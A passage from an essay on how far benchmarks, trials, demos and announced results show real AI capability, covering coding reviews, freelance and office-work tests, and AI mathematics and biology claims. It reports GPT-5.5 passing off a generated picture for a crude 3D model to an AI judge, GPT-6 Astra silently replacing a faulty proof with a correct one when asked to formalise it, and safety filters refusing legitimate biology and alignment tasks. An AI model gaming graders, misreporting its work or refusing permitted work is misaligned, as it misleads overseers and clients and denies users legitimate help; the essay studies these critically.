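- Every model had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a review. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the rejected patches, in which case part of the shortfall comes from how people use the models.

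Approval rates also differed between models in ways the test scores did not reflect. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the number that also passed the review hardly changed. A project choosing between these models would have learned more from a few reviews than from the ranking.

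The gap between tests and reviews might also be widening. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores. But METR considers this weak evidence, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points and is not significant among models that were the best of their time.

The trial has other limits. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68% and made the AI patches look worse by comparison. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR does not claim that newer models would do as badly.

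### Trials with and without AI

Other trials compare people who are allowed to use AI with people who aren't. These trials can show that tools with impressive scores produce disappointing results, but not whether scores rank models correctly, because everyone who uses AI has similar tools.

In a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The slowdown surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The maintainers' reviews make the result less surprising, because a developer who knows the code well may be faster without a patch that passes the tests but needs an hour of repair.

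METR (2026) later reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took part, and AI now shortened their tasks by an estimated 18% (confidence interval: 38% shorter to 9% longer). For 47 new developers, it shortened tasks by an estimated 4% (confidence interval: 15% shorter to 9% longer). Neither result is statistically significant.

METR does not trust these figures, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR's lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

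A trial that leaves out the tasks where AI saves the most time can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. The ten tasks take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the developer leaves out the two long tasks, the trial shows no saving.

Developers also found it hard to record their time because they worked on other things while an agent was running. METR believes AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

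The ten returning developers' results may have changed because people needed time to adapt, or because their tools improved over the same months. The developers who liked AI most may also have been the least willing to return, so the ten may not be representative. A trial could separate the effect of experience from that of better tools by giving experienced and new users the same old model. Neither of METR's trials did this.

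*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that workplace studies can justify claims about the workers and workflows they cover without a benchmark. METR's first trial is therefore good evidence about experts using early-2025 tools on code they know well, but poor evidence about beginners or the models of late 2026. The paper also argues that a simple test can support a ranking in a field where someone has shown that the test predicts results.

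Records of use suggest that firms across the economy are adapting slowly to AI. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared predictions of which tasks AI could speed up with the tasks people use Claude for. In every major group of occupations, the predictions covered a larger share of tasks than actual use did. The gap could also exist because the predictions were too optimistic or because people use other companies' models for some of the tasks.

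### Projects from the freelance market

Some testers try to make scores reflect real work more closely by building a test from paid jobs. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the work at more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours a project, and its value at over $140,000. The projects came from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with a paid professional's work on the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI system's work is at least as good.

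The best system automated 2.5% of the projects when the test first appeared. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 had automated 15 of the 240 projects (6.3%), Opus 4.8 had automated 20 (8.3%) and Fable 5 had automated 38 (15.8%). The 5-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, but the 18-project difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 probably is not.

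Part of the rise since the first results comes from better elicitation. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the first round of tests probably did not bring out what the models could do. In the new round, each model ran in its own company's coding agent, with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Because the models and the setup changed together, the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% does not show how much the models alone improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to use.

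Hua's study of the suspension also covered Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so we can compare the size of Fable 5's lead on several measures.

| Measure | Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 10.8 points (80.0% and 69.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 6.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.6 points |
| Remote Labor Index | 7.5 points (15.8% and 8.3%) |
| Pull requests merged within a week, with access to Fable 5 | 1.4 points (margin from −1.4 to 4.3) |

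Fable 5 is ahead on every measure, though the merge rate can't establish a lead. Its lead varies so much in size that none of these figures could substitute for another. The lead on Terminal-Bench is small because Fable 5's safeguards refused about one task in five, and its score includes Opus 4.8's results on those tasks.

The index also shows how an automatic grader can go wrong on this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built a judge model that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It tuned the judge on four earlier models until its acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. On two newer models, the judge accepted more than twice as many projects as people did, 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.33% for Opus 4.8.

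In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture of the finished room, made with an image generator. A client who opened the 3D file would notice the difference, but an AI judge that struggles with the software would see only the picture. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could use its rankings to follow progress, but its scores would badly mislead a firm deciding whether to replace its freelancers.

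Most projects still fail, apparently mainly because they require abilities that coding benchmarks do not measure. Success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, contrary to the assumption behind METR's time horizon that work which takes people longer is harder for AI models. Models still can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours. A buyer therefore can't use a model's time horizon in software to predict which freelance projects it will complete.

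Slow adaptation did not affect this result, because the models worked alone. A freelancer who used Fable 5 and corrected its mistakes might finish many of the projects it failed, or might make some of its good work worse, as Merali's consultants did.

### Eight-hour tasks in eleven fields

The freelance projects come with a brief and the necessary files, but in many offices, much of the work is finding out what a job needs. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, also tests that part of the work. Under30CEO, a business website, describes a finance task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files. OpenAI's older test of professional work, GDPval, puts everything the model needs in the prompt.

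GDPx covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and software engineering. A model has up to eight hours for each task, and every field counts equally towards the total. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the launch, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

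All 20 models scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. The overall ranking is therefore no help to a law firm, because it comes entirely from other kinds of work. The firm also can't tell from the zeros whether the models nearly succeeded or failed badly. The employer in Spence's signaling model had the same problem when the bar was too high for everyone.

Safety filters led Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to refuse some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and GPT-6 Astra ranks first when those three fields are excluded. A regulator assessing what a model could do for an attacker should treat the lower scores as underestimates, but a biologist with legitimate work should take them at face value because the model will refuse that work too.

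Accounting for cost changes the models' order again. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51.41 per task, Gemini 4 Carbon $16.29 and GPT-6 Astra $53.99. Dividing these figures by the success rates gives roughly $430, $150 and $560 per success, if the buyer can recognise a success without paying someone to check.

Low scores on GDPx could mean that the models cannot find and combine scattered information, which SemiAnalysis set out to test. They could also mean that scores on self-contained tests were too high. Running the same task twice, once with the files to search and once with the relevant facts in the prompt, would distinguish these explanations. A model that passes only when given the facts has trouble finding them.

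Future high scores on GDPx will need the same scrutiny as any other display of capability. According to Tamindir, 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks. If they also sell similar tasks to developers, models could improve at these tasks without improving at the jobs the tasks are meant to represent. SemiAnalysis plans to update the test every three to six months, but that would not prevent this problem if the same start-ups write the new questions.

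## Case reports: demos, solved problems and checkable proofs

Benchmarks and trials record failures as well as successes. A demonstration, or an announcement that an AI system has solved a problem, usually shows a single success. How much an evaluator can learn from that success depends on who chose it, how many failed attempts went unreported, and who can check it.

One success can prove that something is possible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes recent AI solutions to open problems in mathematics as an "existence proof" of this kind. But a developer could announce the same success whether its system solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts or every time, and a customer with a problem of their own needs to know which.

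### Demos and claims that sellers chose

In 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which Gemini seemed to comment aloud, in real time, on a person's drawings and hand movements. Google later confirmed that it had given the model still images and written prompts. It had also shortened the answers and cut the waiting time, as a note under the video said. So the video was some evidence that Gemini could interpret pictures, but not that it could hold a conversation about what it was watching. Google had also chosen every scene, and viewers could not know how many others had gone badly.

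Regulators can penalise such claims. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, brought a case against DoNotPay, which had sold its chatbot service as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, agreeing to pay and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC had to show only that the company had no grounds for its claim, not that the chatbot gave bad advice. This kind of enforcement penalises sellers who never tested their product, but it does little about sellers who ran many tests and advertised the best result.

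Outside experts can sometimes check a claim much faster than a regulator. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public catalogue of the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found already published solutions that he had not known about. "Open" in his catalogue meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had shown a useful skill in searching the literature, which is different from solving open problems.

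### A test paid for by one of the contestants

Independent tests are supposed to prevent sellers from choosing what to show. At the end of 2024 OpenAI promoted its new model o3 partly through its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from expert mathematicians. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, that the two organisations had agreed not to disclose this until o3's release, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the funding became public just after the record score. It also reports that the final version of o3 did worse than the preview on another test, ARC-AGI, so the launch results were also a poor guide to the model that customers received.

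Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems, so Branford and Kraft go further than the evidence when they argue that the FrontierMath deal invalidates the very idea of evaluation. The harm was that readers took the score for an independent result and didn't know they had reason to discount it. They could not have told from the score alone whether OpenAI had earned it honestly.

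Epoch AI has since become more open about its funding. It acknowledges on its *FrontierMath* page for a newer benchmark, Open Problems, that OpenAI funded the original one, and says that Epoch developed the new one independently and is its sole owner. Epoch also names a grant from Schmidt Sciences at the top of its *FrontierMath* announcement of the pilot version.

Each task in Open Problems comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch sells access to these verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. Since nobody knows the answers, a developer can't train on them, but a developer with a verifier can privately check as many attempts as it likes and announce only the one that passes. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this.

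### Sixty-eight open problems and the number of attempts

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao described the evidence about AI and research mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents "a selection of ten results", from which readers cannot work out a success rate.

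Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a test to supply the missing numbers. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems in his catalogue, looking for those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, without internet access or human help. It has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

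A prerelease version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the two results separately and counts only the first as a score.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
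|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

A company with these results could truthfully have announced that its model had solved five famous problems, one of them dating from 1931. But the model succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%, and seven further problems outside the table also stayed unsolved. Including the repeats, the computing cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

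Counting attempts can also make a result more impressive. Astra solved problem 74 six times in a row, which would happen less than 5% of the time if it had only a 60% chance on each attempt. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and a single success could not have shown this. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six solutions contain three distinct arguments.

Problems 548 and 571 are different. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Astra may therefore be able to solve some of the 56 problems it failed on every attempt, and would probably have solved a few of them with more attempts.

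Even the score of 2 depended on how costs were counted. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra solved problem 1 during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score because the attempt had cost $405 at the true prices. They acknowledge that this correction is imperfect, because Astra had paced its work using a budget counter that showed the wrong amount.

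The success on Problem 1 concerned how small the largest number can be in a set of whole numbers where every possible selection has a different sum. Doubling gives 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for *n* numbers the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power *n*. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods, so experts need time to judge how much of a solution is new.

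The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find an argument and then fail to write it in Lean. An earlier OpenAI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average. The exceptions include two of the most prominent results.

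This time OpenAI did disclose how many problems it tried. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 and published the results it judged significant. The 372 families equal 9% of that total, but this is not a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out solutions it considered minor and one family may answer several problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The list would show whether the model fails mainly on the hardest problems or unpredictably.

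It is also unclear who chose the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect that the model itself posed some. A model that picks its own questions could favour those it can answer, so its successes would be weaker evidence of how well it would do on other people's questions.

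Bloom's list is a partial check, because he had fixed it before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. If OpenAI's model attempted all 68, it solved at most a quarter. That is far more than Astra solved on $300 a problem, although OpenAI's model was newer and the methods and budgets differed.

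OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. It published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Sutherland, in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model. Readers can check many of the proofs themselves, but they have only OpenAI's account of how the model found them.

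### What a machine-checked proof establishes

About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae. Human readers must check the rest. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction used in the other two. It also reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, some for faults in the proofs and one only for an outdated citation. Some papers build on others, so one mistake can invalidate several, and the 722 manuscripts should not be counted as independent successes.

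These early corrections do not give an error rate, because readers found them in a day and serious refereeing takes months. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the unformalised proofs.

A Lean proof is close to an index, a signal that a sender cannot fake, because the small program at Lean's core accepts a proof only if every step follows, whoever wrote it. A proof that a model found on its thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on its first, so hidden attempts do not weaken it as evidence, unlike the product demo, which a vendor could quietly repeat.

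Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the problem people wanted to solve. Otherwise a model could prove an easier statement that looks similar. In FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed the statements that AI had translated into Lean, and a program rejects any submission that alters a statement or adds an assumption.

The other is whether the Lean proof matches the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the original equals 1 and the factored version equals −1. When they asked Astra to write this proof in Lean, it instead supplied a correct proof with the right factors. A person who saw only that Lean had accepted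 the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that Lean has not checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

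They also prove that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because settling the ambiguities in such texts is harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still compare a single paper with its Lean code line by line, since the result concerns all possible texts. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code, but mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper cannot.

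When OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, it released the model's output for two of them. The third was a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, a theory in physics, which OpenAI kept private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until outsiders can read the proof, they have little more than OpenAI's word for it, though OpenAI's reputation would suffer if the proof turned out to be wrong.

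Outsiders have also organised a test, First Proof, for proofs that nobody has put into Lean. It uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. OpenAI reports in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran an internal model on all ten first-round problems in February 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round the organisers tested four systems themselves, and that referees passed at least one answer for seven of the ten problems. The four displays below differ in what an outsider can know about them.

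| Display | Who chose the problems | What outsiders know about attempts | Who can check the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom, before any model ran | Every official attempt and its cost | Anyone with Lean |
| First Proof, second round | Mathematicians who had already solved them | 39 submissions from four systems | Thirty referees who did not know the source |
| October manuscripts | Unclear | About 4,000 problems posed, with failures unpublished | Anyone with Lean for about 42% of main results, specialists for the rest |
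| Yang–Mills proof | A prize committee, long before | Little | Five physicists |

### From one proof to the next job

A correct proof is weak evidence that a model will solve the next problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any problem of a certain kind. A company that tries 4,000 of them can expect 40 solutions, each as valid as one from a model that always succeeds, but a customer who brings one problem has only a 1% chance of getting it solved. The customer could at least use Lean to check the answer, which makes an unreliable system far more useful in mathematics than in work that nobody can check.

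A model may also be able to prove a theorem without having related skills. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A proof checker tests none of this, nor does it test whether a model can find a question worth asking, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider the harder part of much research.

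### Who found the enzyme?

Biology often has no equivalent of Lean, and it can be hard to establish even who made a discovery. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria, centred on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database of DNA sequences. They identified 3,500 of these enzymes and selected the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

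Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system might represent a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Investors had apparently reacted to a possible use that nobody had tested. Anthropic's researchers had not established what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

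Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group had not published the finding, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with Anthropic's models in the process. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Anthropic trained later models on this material.

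Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic had acknowledged earlier research identifying the enzyme and claimed to have discovered only the pattern beside it. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

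Mestre's account makes it more likely that the pattern is real and worth studying, since his group had noticed it too. If he is right, Claude was not the first to find it, but a biotechnology company that wants to search DNA databases doesn't need Claude to have been first. A rediscovery is as good evidence of Claude's ability as a discovery, provided Claude found the pattern without any trace of the Copenhagen group's work. If that work had leaked into its training, the search is much weaker evidence.

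Outsiders cannot settle this from the result, because the DNA pattern looks the same either way. Anthropic's scientists did not publish the exact prompts, which might show how much they steered the search. An auditor with access to the training data could look for the group's unpublished findings. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the group found the pattern. If that model found it too, a leak could not explain the result. If it failed, the question would remain open, since an older model might be less capable.
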